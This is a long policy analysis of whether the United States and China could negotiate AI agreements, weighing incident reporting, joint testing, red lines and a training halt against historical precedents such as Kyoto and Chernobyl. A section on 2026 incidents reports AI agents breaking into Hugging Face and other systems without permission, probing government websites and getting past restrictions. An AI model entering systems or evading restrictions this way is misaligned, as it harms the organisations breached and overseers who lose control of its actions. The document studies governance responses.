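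A Democratic Congress will be able to press the president even on agreements that need no vote. In VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Yun Sun of the Stimson Center mentioned hearings, investigations and oversight, and thought pressure could come over Taiwan, trade, Chinese investment and human rights. She still thought Trump's preferences would matter a great deal. Democrats may be more open than Trump to regulating AI, but a senator who favors limits on AI could still vote against a deal that gave China advanced chips in return.

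### How China decides

Under Chinese law, the State Council, the country's cabinet, concludes treaties and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies the important ones. The committee has about 170 members and does not openly reject proposals that the Communist Party leadership supports. By the time it votes, the party has already made the main decisions in the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, led by Xi Jinping, and in its commissions on foreign affairs, technology and cyberspace.

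Even when a small group of leaders decides whether to approve an agreement, domestic opponents without a formal vote can make it harder to negotiate. In April 1999, Premier Zhu Rongji went to Washington with large concessions on China's entry to the World Trade Organization. President Clinton turned the offer down, and his trade officials published it. Ministries and protected industries in China learned how much Zhu had been willing to give up, and he came under heavy criticism at home. This opposition made it harder for him to bargain, but the two governments still reached a deal that November because the top leadership wanted one.

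The foreign ministry wants China to have a larger role in writing global rules on AI. The army and the Ministry of State Security would probably care more about what inspectors could see, and the industry ministry about the costs to Chinese developers. Outsiders can rarely observe debates between these agencies, but they can see who attends the talks. The economic negotiators led the discussion of AI before the September summit. If officials from the army or state security joined later rounds, it would suggest that Beijing was seriously considering inspections, or at least wanted to know what they would involve.

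China can also use its formal ratification procedure to delay a treaty. It signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 and sent it to the legislature, which still has not ratified it. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay comes from opposition at home and how much from a decision to wait for the United States.

If Xi approves a text, other Chinese institutions are unlikely to overturn it. That makes involuntary defection less likely than in Washington, but it gives foreign governments little protection if he changes his mind.

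### Kyoto, 1997–2001

American negotiators sometimes know the Senate's terms and still sign an agreement that doesn't meet them. In 1992 the Senate approved the UN climate convention, which set no binding limits on emissions. Three years later, the convention's members agreed to negotiate limits for industrial countries only. This left out the 129 countries that the convention classed as developing, including China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea.

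Senators Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, proposed a resolution against such a deal. The text, the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), declared that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that failed either of two tests:

- If it set new limits for industrial countries, it also had to set specific, scheduled limits for developing countries "within the same compliance period".
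- It must not seriously harm the American economy.

The resolution also asked that any treaty sent to the Senate come with an account of the laws it would require and an analysis of its costs. The Senate adopted it 95 to 0 on 25 July 1997, with five senators not voting, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). A newspaper article reprinted in that day's Congressional Record (1997) described it as a non-binding resolution with 65 sponsors.

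The senators had different reasons for voting yes. In *Statement of Senator Robert C. Byrd*, Byrd feared that the protocol could damage American industry and still fail to address a threat to the global environment. James Inhofe, who later called global warming a hoax, and John Kerry, who later became the American climate envoy, both voted for the resolution. The 95 votes are good evidence that a treaty violating the two conditions would fail, but they do not show how many senators would have supported one that met them.

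In Kyoto that December, the United States accepted a target of averaging 7 percent below its 1990 emissions over 2008–2012. Developing countries accepted no new limits, so the protocol failed the first condition. Whether it failed the second was debatable, since Clinton's economic advisers thought trading emission permits would keep the costs modest.

The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol on 12 November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. Clinton said he would wait for meaningful participation by key developing countries, which did not come. In March 2001 Bush withdrew American support for the protocol, which the United States had never ratified, objecting that it exempted most of the world and would hurt the economy. His objections essentially matched the Senate's two conditions.

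The Kyoto Protocol could take effect without the United States only because of how the parties had written the entry-into-force threshold. It required 55 ratifications, including industrial countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States accounted for about 36 percent, so almost all the other large emitters in the group had to join. Russia's ratification finally met the threshold, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

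Putnam expected that negotiators who were certain of the win-sets would not bring home a text that would fail. Clinton's team may have hoped to change the Senate's mind later, or may have valued the signature for its effect abroad. Either way, an analyst in 1997 could have predicted the outcome from a public vote five months before the conference. The Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to none in 1988, when the costs were low and many producers had accepted controls.

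For AI, the first condition would favor a ceiling that bound China from the same day. The second would be much harder to meet, because a ceiling would limit one of the main sources of American investment. Before talks began, senators who wanted to help negotiators could pass a resolution of their own that listed the terms they would accept as well as those they would refuse.

### Where the companies stand

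AI companies have no vote on a treaty, but they can lobby those who do, and governments would need their cooperation to carry one out. The most prominent call for restraint from inside the industry is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September 2026. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others.

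Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules a few days earlier. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". Employees have also made their case in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The letter does not commit their employers, but companies that compete for a small number of researchers have reason to listen to them.

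These statements fall well short of support for a treaty. A company can admit evaluators and still oppose a ceiling on training once it sees the proposed limit. The promise to admit evaluators may matter most for verification, since evaluators already working inside a laboratory could check compliance with some of a treaty's requirements. But American companies would be much less likely to welcome evaluators whom China had helped to choose.

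Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can hold back by itself, at least for a while, but not that it would keep doing so while its rivals released better models.

Some investors object more strongly. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has backed many AI companies, argued in 2023 that slowing AI would lead to deaths the technology could have prevented. David Sacks, the White House adviser and a venture investor, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to obtain rules that would hurt start-ups. He has also warned that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

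The strength of these objections depends on the agreement. Andreessen's objection applies to any real slowdown, and a government would have to weigh the delayed benefits against the danger. The complaint about start-ups applies more to an expensive licensing system than to a high ceiling on training, which would hold back the largest developers and let smaller ones catch up. Fear of losing to China is a good reason to reject a limit on American companies alone, but a weaker reason to reject a verified limit on both countries.

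Both sides have spent money on elections. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Because Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, Altman's public support for pacing does not fully show what people at OpenAI want from Congress.

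### What voters have told pollsters

Most Americans seem to favor international rules on AI when the idea is described to them. In early 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed about 3,600 registered voters, who read arguments for and against each proposal before answering. Roughly three-quarters, including majorities of both parties, supported a proposal for the United States to seek a new international agency that would set standards for large AI projects and inspect them.

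In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in the spring of 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to prioritize keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 9 percent preferred developing it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The question did not mention an international agreement, so it measures only opinions on the trade-off between rules and speed.

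Both polls predate the incidents of 2026, and support may have grown since. Neither asked whether respondents would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centers or give up a lead over China. Opponents of a treaty would raise both points, and support for a general idea often falls once a campaign starts.

Senators also have to believe that voters will punish or reward them over the issue. In the November elections, when Republicans lost both houses of Congress, voters had other worries. CBS News cited the war in Iran and fuel prices in the Alaska race, and Arab News' *Democrat Colom wins Mississippi Senate seat* (2026) cited the cost of living in Mississippi. A senator who opposed an AI treaty today would probably risk little. People who expect an accident to make an agreement possible are partly expecting it to make opposition riskier for senators.

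### Chernobyl, 1986

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine lost control of reactor 4 during a safety test. Explosions destroyed the reactor, and a fire spread radioactive material across Europe for about ten days. Two workers died that night, and 28 firefighters and plant staff died of radiation sickness over the following months. The authorities did not evacuate the nearby city of Pripyat until the afternoon of 27 April.

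Other governments received no warning. On the morning of 28 April, monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radiation on a worker's shoes. Swedish officials ruled out a leak of their own, traced the material to the Soviet Union and asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet television reported the accident that evening in a few sentences.

On 5 May, the leaders of seven large industrial democracies, meeting in Tokyo, called for a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, finally spoke about Chernobyl on television on 14 May and proposed an international system for prompt warning. A week later, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board asked for draft texts. Experts from about 60 countries wrote them in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August. In late August, a Soviet delegation gave foreign specialists an unusually frank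 account of the accident.

The agency's members adopted two conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion. Under the notification convention, a state must immediately report a nuclear accident that might spread significant radiation to another country, and say when and where it happened. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily. Under the assistance convention, a state can ask others for help after an accident. The states it asks must quickly say whether they can help, but they are not required to do so.

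The notification convention took effect on 27 October 1986 and the assistance convention four months later. The Soviet Union ratified both in December 1986, and the United States followed in 1988.

Neither convention required safer reactors. Some governments wanted binding minimum standards, but states with large nuclear industries preferred to keep authority over their own plants. The Convention on Nuclear Safety came only in 1994, after the Soviet collapse increased concern about old Soviet reactors. It sets general duties, such as having an independent regulator, and relies on members to review one another's reports. It contains no detailed technical standards and no penalties.

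The Chernobyl accident clearly mattered, since governments named it as the reason for the talks. But the drafters already had voluntary guidelines to work from. The International Atomic Energy Agency had prepared them after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and published them in 1984 and 1985. They covered emergency assistance and the reporting of radioactive releases that cross borders. Gorbachev, who had been in power for only a year, also had reason to show that he was more open than his predecessors. Brezhnev's government might have concealed such an accident, as it did the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

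| Accident | International response | Time taken | Binding safety standards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Voluntary guidelines on reporting and assistance | About 5 years | No |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | None, while Soviet officials hid the cause | – | No |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance | 5 months | Only general duties, in 1994 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Declaration on reactor safety | About 4 years | No; an attempt to amend the 1994 convention failed |

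Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and three of them involve nuclear power. The Cuban missile crisis is evidence against this pattern, because a binding ban on most nuclear tests followed within ten months. But a draft of the treaty already existed, and the ban still allowed underground tests. In all of these cases, fear produced agreement fastest where the obligation was light or where negotiators had already drafted the text.

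### The incidents of 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents reached systems they had no permission to enter. Between 11 and 13 July, agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests dating back to April. VOA reported that Australia later attributed a breach of its health data portal to an OpenAI agent. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites.

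If these incidents changed what governments would accept, their statements should differ before and after July:

| Date in 2026 | Incident or disclosure | Official statement or action |
|---|---|---|
| February | | American delegation in New Delhi rejects global governance of AI |
| May | | Trump and Xi agree to a dialogue on AI |
| June | | Trump signs an order on voluntary vetting of advanced models |
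| July | Break-in at Hugging Face; Anthropic's disclosure | |
| August | Investigators report that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack | |
| Mid-September | | Trump dismisses calls for guardrails on AI |
| 24–25 September | OpenAI discloses the probing of government sites | The United States and China establish the dialogue and agree to set up an incident channel |
| 29 September | | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord |
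| 10 November | | Bessent outlines exchanges on testing models, human control and serious incidents |
| 19 November | | Trump and Xi agree on human involvement in military decisions |

The agreement to hold a dialogue came two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot have caused it. The incident channel came after the break-in, and Paul Triolo suggested that a warning be triggered when an agent enters systems without permission, as had just happened. The incidents plausibly made the channel easier to agree on. But Bessent had already spoken of a protocol on AI in May, and the two presidents needed results for their September summit. The case that the incidents had an influence would be weaker if a proposal for the channel turned out to date from before July, and stronger if a negotiator described how the incidents changed the talks.

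The American position on limits was the same in Shenzhen in November as it had been in New Delhi in February. The November understanding on military decisions had a precedent in the 2024 nuclear statement. Neither Bessent's nor Xinhua's account mentions the summer's break-ins, at least as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports them.

The effect on the companies is easier to establish, because they explained their decisions. OpenAI paused training that involved tools for its most capable models after one of its agents got past restrictions in September, and said it would resume only once it had better safeguards. A pause like this may reduce pressure for an agreement by suggesting that developers can handle the problem themselves. It also gives governments evidence that a developer can stop without going out of business, though a pause of weeks harms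 a developer far less than one of years.

The 2026 incidents also differed from Chernobyl in who was harmed. Fallout from Chernobyl landed on other countries, which then wanted a promise that they would be warned of future accidents. Most of the known AI break-ins involved American models and American targets, so China had less to complain about and the US government could treat them as a domestic matter. No deaths have been linked to the break-ins. If AI agents from one country shut down hospitals in another, the incident would resemble Chernobyl more closely, but the country harmed might mistake it for an attack.

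Even a serious accident might frighten only one government. The other might still gain by racing alone, as in the earlier example of two states that disagree about how bad a disaster would be. A failure in an American laboratory might convince American leaders of the danger but persuade Chinese leaders that they had a chance to catch up.

Governments can prepare for an accident without knowing when one will come. In 1986, the guidelines written after Three Mile Island let experts finish two conventions in less than four weeks. American and Chinese officials could agree now on what counts as an incident, what each side would report and how quickly. If they also wanted to be able to agree on a training limit after an accident, they would need to draft its text and work out the inspections in advance.

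## Four proposed AI agreements put to the tests

Officials who wanted a draft ready before the next accident could start from agreements that researchers and campaigners have already proposed, which range from warnings about accidents to a halt on training the largest models. This section judges four of these proposals on all seven conditions. A condition is met if the known facts would let a deal succeed on that point, partly met if they would allow only a weaker deal, and not met if they would prevent one. Informed people disagree about some of these judgments.

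### A duty to report serious incidents

The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 leave each government free to say nothing. No government has published a text that would oblige it to speak, but the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents suggests what one might contain:

- Each government immediately warns the other when an AI system developed or run on its territory enters computers in the other country without permission, or threatens deaths or serious damage there.
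- The warning gives the time and place of the incident, the systems affected and whether anyone has stopped it.
- Each government requires its developers to report such incidents to it within 24 hours.
- Military systems are exempt, as nuclear weapons were in 1986.

Only the United States and China have to take part. Both have agreed to set up a channel, so both presumably see some value in warnings. The United States would probably send more warnings at first, because most of this year's known break-ins involved American models. Neither country would have to slow its developers, so the gap between them matters little. Companies that sell models abroad might lose customers after an embarrassing report, but a foreign victim can already cause the same damage by going public.

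Verification would be patchy. A hospital may notice that a foreign AI agent has broken in, but outsiders cannot see a failure that stays inside a laboratory. These gaps are tolerable here, because a government that never hears about an accident is no worse off than it is now.

The main obstacle is domestic law. No US federal law requires companies to send these reports to the federal government, and China's rules do not clearly cover harm abroad. A president could accept the agreement's reporting duty without Senate approval, but he would probably need Congress to impose a 24-hour deadline on companies. It is uncertain whether such a law would pass. OpenAI has asked for mandatory safety rules and Democrats will soon control both houses, but Trump could veto a bill.

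The two governments could start with a more modest step. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposed in July that they share some information about new threats and the best ways to detect and contain dangerous capabilities. Each side would choose what to disclose, so neither would need a new law. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Such talks would be useful, but a government could take part for years without admitting any failures.

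### Common tests before release

Scholefield and colleagues call their proposal a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could keep building larger models as long as testers were satisfied that the risk was acceptable. The main terms are:

- Government AI safety institutes set a threshold of training computation and revise it over time. The proposal gives no number.
- Public testers examine every model above the threshold during its development, with access to at least some of its inner workings.
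- If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, its government must make the developer pause.
- Auditors, who could come from approved private firms, check each developer's security and management.
- Cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computing power they use.

Ideally, the rules would also cover military models. The treaty would need the United States and China to join, and later any other state whose developers came close to the frontier.

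Under this proposal, a bad test result would stop work on an unfinished model, which goes further than testing before release. Washington already wants to discuss testing practices with Beijing, so the tests fit its interests, but the power to pause work conflicts with them because Washington rejects any outside power to hold back American development.

The proposal also leaves open what happens when the institutes disagree. A lenient institute could approve every model if each institute judged only its own country's models, but a foreign institute with the power to demand a pause would need access to a rival's most valuable secrets. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries, and would have to accept one another's results. The United States would then have to rely on a Chinese institute's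 assessment of a Chinese model, and China has not joined the existing network of institutes.

A pause could also change who is ahead. If the leading American developer had a six-month lead and testers stopped it for three months, it would lose half that lead unless Chinese developers had to stop too.

Experts disagree about how much the tests can prove. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that the tests cannot certify a model as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. On this view, a high score is weak grounds for ordering a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers prove that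 their models are safe, so an unclear result would count against the developer. That rule would be safer, but it would also stop more models and make the treaty harder to sign.

Existing law helps only a little, because California and China test for different dangers and Congress would have to make federal vetting compulsory. Exporters would also face different burdens. Testers would have more reason to be strict with a Chinese company that publishes a model's weights, because it cannot take them back, than with an American company that sells access to a closed model and can correct the model later.

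A smaller agreement could leave out the power to pause and keep only a joint test for one shared danger, with each government testing its own developers' models and sharing the results. American interests would no longer be an obstacle, but the next obstacle would be that no federal law requires the test.

### A ban on named uses or capabilities

A red line is a use or behavior of AI that governments would forbid under any circumstances. In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a research and advocacy group, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organization.

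The organizers do not endorse any particular line, so governments have no list to accept or reject. Their examples include bans on:

- letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure
- systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization

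Which states must join depends on what the agreement bans. A ban on autonomous weapons would need Russia as well as the United States and China, while a ban on self-improving systems would mainly need the states that host frontier developers.

The organizers call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". That is fair for nuclear launches, on which the United States and China already agree, but wrong for autonomous weapons, since the United States and Russia opposed binding rules in November. Governments might accept the ban on self-improvement because a laboratory could comply by having a manager approve each experiment. A stricter ban would slow research and so affect the race.

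Existing rules cover some of the examples. The European Union bans certain uses of AI. In 2021, the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance, but it is not legally binding.

Verification is the main difficulty. The organizers want limits that inspectors can check, but most of their examples are as hard to observe from outside as the Shenzhen promise on military operations. A laboratory's model could improve itself overnight without anyone else knowing. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, which they cite as a precedent, would not meet their standard. The release of a dangerous open-weight model is much easier to detect, because anyone can download the model and test it. But a ban on such releases would affect Chinese exporters most. Z.ai's signature suggests that not all of them reject the principle,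 although the company's next models might be capable enough for the ban to cover them.

The organizers have held six workshops and spoken with diplomats from more than twenty countries. The governments they name as workshop participants include Britain, Brazil, India and Japan, but not the United States or China. The organizers suggest that willing countries could start without the rest, or that the UN General Assembly could invite negotiations. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) lists the UN's role among the subjects on which American and Chinese policy conflict. The organizers also count Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who support binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his Paris speech or American policy since.

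A president could accept a red line in a declaration without a vote in Congress, but a treaty with an independent enforcement body would be much harder to get approved. As of early December 2026, no agreement between governments meets the organizers' description, and the organizers' deadline is only weeks away.

### A halt or a long pause in frontier training

The most demanding proposals limit what developers may train. Scher and colleagues would stop progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Gan summarizes the plan's schedule and inspections.

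| | Halt proposed by Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | As soon as governments agree | Deal in 2029, pause in 2035 |
| What stops | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research toward superintelligence | Frontier development, once AI reaches the level of top human experts |
| What continues | Existing models; runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations with approval; smaller runs freely | Development under joint regulation until 2035 |
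| End | When it is safe, possibly after decades | 2040 |
| Checks | Monitored chips, interviews, whistleblowers | Declared computing power, chip counts, audited data centers, open research |

Both plans need the United States and China to join first. The halt would also need Taiwan and the Netherlands to join early, and eventually every state that could host a large training run.

The two plans differ on when to stop. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because after that governments would have to control its use as well as training. They add that nobody can reliably predict when that point will come. Plan A lets countries get more of the technology's benefits first. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor. Waiting requires less of governments today, but by 2035 inspectors would have far more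 chips to monitor.

Neither government has offered to stop. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will did not yet exist, and repeated this in the version published in July 2026.

People disagree about whether China would want such a deal. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads in batteries, drones, industrial robots and electricity, and may not believe that being eight months behind in AI will ruin it. A reply from Plan A's side concedes that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but says the United States would then have more. It adds that the country falling behind generally has more reason to want one. However, the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear weapons when it rejected the Baruch Plan, which is a reason not to rely on this pattern.

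No country's law limits the size of a training run. The proposed ceiling is one hundredth of the size at which California starts to require safety reports, and the training run for DeepSeek's R1 model was about four times the ceiling. Developers would have to stop much of their ordinary work as well as their largest projects.

Exporters would lose sales, though customers would still need chips to run existing models. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares the market for ozone-depleting chemicals in the 1980s, about $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. A company's value is not comparable with a year's sales, but Scher is surely right that AI companies have more to lose. The American government may also lose revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that American companies could sell advanced chips to China if they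 gave the government 25 percent of the revenue, according to FDD (2025), a think tank that opposed the deal. Chinese orders have been few so far, so the government would lose little.

Large data centers are fairly easy to find, and Scher estimated that about three factories make the main component of the most advanced AI chips. He was unsure about smaller data centers and called the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Scher and colleagues estimate that without that ban, the computation needed for a given level of ability would keep falling by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission.

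Both plans would also be hard to get approved at home. A separate text, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives governments 120 days to move all but small groups of chips into monitored facilities. Its council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. Each member has one vote, and a majority can order an inspection. The agency's director could tighten the training ceiling immediately for up to 30 days, before the council voted. Smaller states would prefer this to the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, but the Senate and the Chinese leadership would probably refuse to let other states outvote them, as Moscow refused in 1946.

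Plan A has almost no procedure for settling disputes. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, each country could destroy the other's computing power but would lose its own. Otherwise, the two presidents would bargain. The critique objects that experts may never agree that a training method is dangerous, whereas radar can show a missile launch. A leader might also use the threat in an unrelated dispute. The reply is that open research and mutual threats would still be better than an uncontrolled race. That may be true, but a government would want to know how disputes end before it gave a rival so much power over its economy.

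Voters may also worry that governments could spy on people who use AI, because governments would have physical access to most of the chips that run it. Plan A's side replies that the plan would still work if it allowed much more private use. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the people who wrote the plan individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. They also see a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years.

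### The results, and why nobody should add them up

| Condition | Duty to report incidents | Testing treaty | Red lines | Halt or pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | Met: both agreed to a channel | Not met: Washington rejects an outside power to pause | Partly: depends on the line | Not met: neither has offered to stop (disputed) |
| Capability gap | Met: nobody slows down | Partly: a pause could cost half a lead | Partly: a strict self-improvement ban would affect the race | Not met: the follower may expect to catch up (disputed) |
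| Domestic rules | Not met: no federal duty to report | Partly: tests exist but differ in purpose | Partly: Europe bans some uses | Not met: no state caps training |
| Exporters | Met: few sales at risk | Partly: open-weight developers risk more | Partly: a release ban would hit Chinese developers | Not met: chip and cloud companies lose sales |
| Verification | Partly: laboratories can hide failures | Not met: tests cannot certify safety (disputed) | Not met: most examples are invisible from outside | Partly: large sites are visible, research is not (disputed) |
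| Participation | Met: two states are enough | Partly: China is outside the network of institutes | Partly: willing states lack the main developers | Partly: others might follow the two leaders (disputed) |
| Approval at home | Partly: needs a law on reporting (disputed) | Not met: federal vetting is voluntary | Partly: a declaration is easy, a treaty hard | Not met: needs 67 senators or a new law |
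| **Binds first** | **Domestic rules** | **Interests** | **Verification** | **Interests** |

The condition that binds first is the first unmet one in the order of testing. Until it is met, progress on later conditions will not produce a deal. For example, better chip monitoring would make a halt easier to check but would not make Trump want one.

Adding up the scores would hide a failure on a single condition. Suppose each condition is scored out of 10. A treaty with 9 points on six conditions and none on approval at home would total 54, while a treaty with 6 points on all seven would total 42. The first treaty could never take effect, because a necessary party could not get it approved.

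Negotiators can sometimes meet a failed condition by changing the terms, for example by compensating an exporter. If a necessary party prefers having no agreement, they can win it over only by offering something it values more.

### Is any serious agreement negotiable now?

Leicht thinks meaningful agreements are nearly impossible before the most powerful systems exist. Besides America's limited need for foreign help, he points to distrust. Washington would suspect a proposal led by China, and both powers might see one from a middle power as an attempt to catch up. He adds that researchers have made verification more technically feasible, but governments are still unwilling to expose their most valuable models.

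Chris McGuire, who doubts that relations between the two countries allow much more than the September summit produced, gives a related reason. He said in remarks reported by VOA that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

Some supporters of a treaty reply that critics demand details too early. Trade negotiators usually start with a shared goal and discover each side's limits during the talks. The nuclear powers agreed that they wanted to avoid nuclear war long before they agreed on how to count missiles, which took several treaties. These supporters think it is premature to say that China or the United States would never accept a limit, because neither has had to respond to a full package of concessions.

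That is a good answer to the objection that nobody knows the right training threshold, but a weaker one to Leicht's doubt that governments share the goal. Washington and Beijing both want to avoid accidents, but they have not agreed that nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe. The pandemic treaty shows the risk of starting with a vague aim. Governments agreed in 2021 that they needed a binding text, but not on what it should achieve. The resulting treaty leaves each country in control of its own health policy and commits it to little.

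Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready, but argue for preparing the terms now so leaders have something to adopt when they become alarmed. They would begin with transparency and confidence-building, then add restrictions as political will grows. Leicht also wants proposals ready "in the drawer", but he expects leaders in a crisis to take a few simple measures and ignore a long treaty. The two positions are closer than they look, because MIRI's annotated draft says separate treaties would probably cover its different parts, and leaders could adopt some of those parts alone.

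They disagree more seriously about timing. Leicht expects governments to act after a shock. Scher and colleagues warn that chips will spread and secret facilities may appear while governments wait, which would make a halt harder to verify. If both are right, governments may become willing to accept a halt only after inspectors can no longer verify it.

The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argued before the September meeting that the companies and other groups needed for pacing might not engage until the US or Chinese government made pacing a priority. It thought self-interest could support an agreement without trust. The meeting produced no announced commitment to slow development.

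The pessimists are right about binding limits on training for now, because no evidence shows that either government prefers such limits to racing. But they are too pessimistic if a duty to admit dangerous failures counts as a serious agreement, because the two governments could remove most of the obstacles to it by changing their own laws.

### What would change these judgments

The changes to watch for on the duty to report incidents are a federal reporting law in the United States and a Chinese rule on harm abroad. If a serious incident occurred before those changes and one government learned of it from the news, that would suggest even the voluntary channel was failing.

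Common testing would be more likely if Washington made its vetting of new models compulsory. American and Chinese testers could also run the same test on an open-weight model and compare results. Neither side would have to reveal a secret, because anyone can download the model. Matching results would give each government some reason to trust the other's tests, although it would still have to accept the other's results on closed models without checking them.

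A red line would become a real proposal once the United States or China sponsored a text that defined the forbidden act and the evidence that would prove a breach. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are an early opportunity for either country to do this.

A public offer by either government of mutual limits and inspections would be a much stronger sign that a halt or pause could be negotiated than new inspection technology would be. A compulsory national register of AI chips would be a weaker sign than such an offer. It would give inspectors a starting point if the government later decided to stop, but it would not show that the government wanted to.
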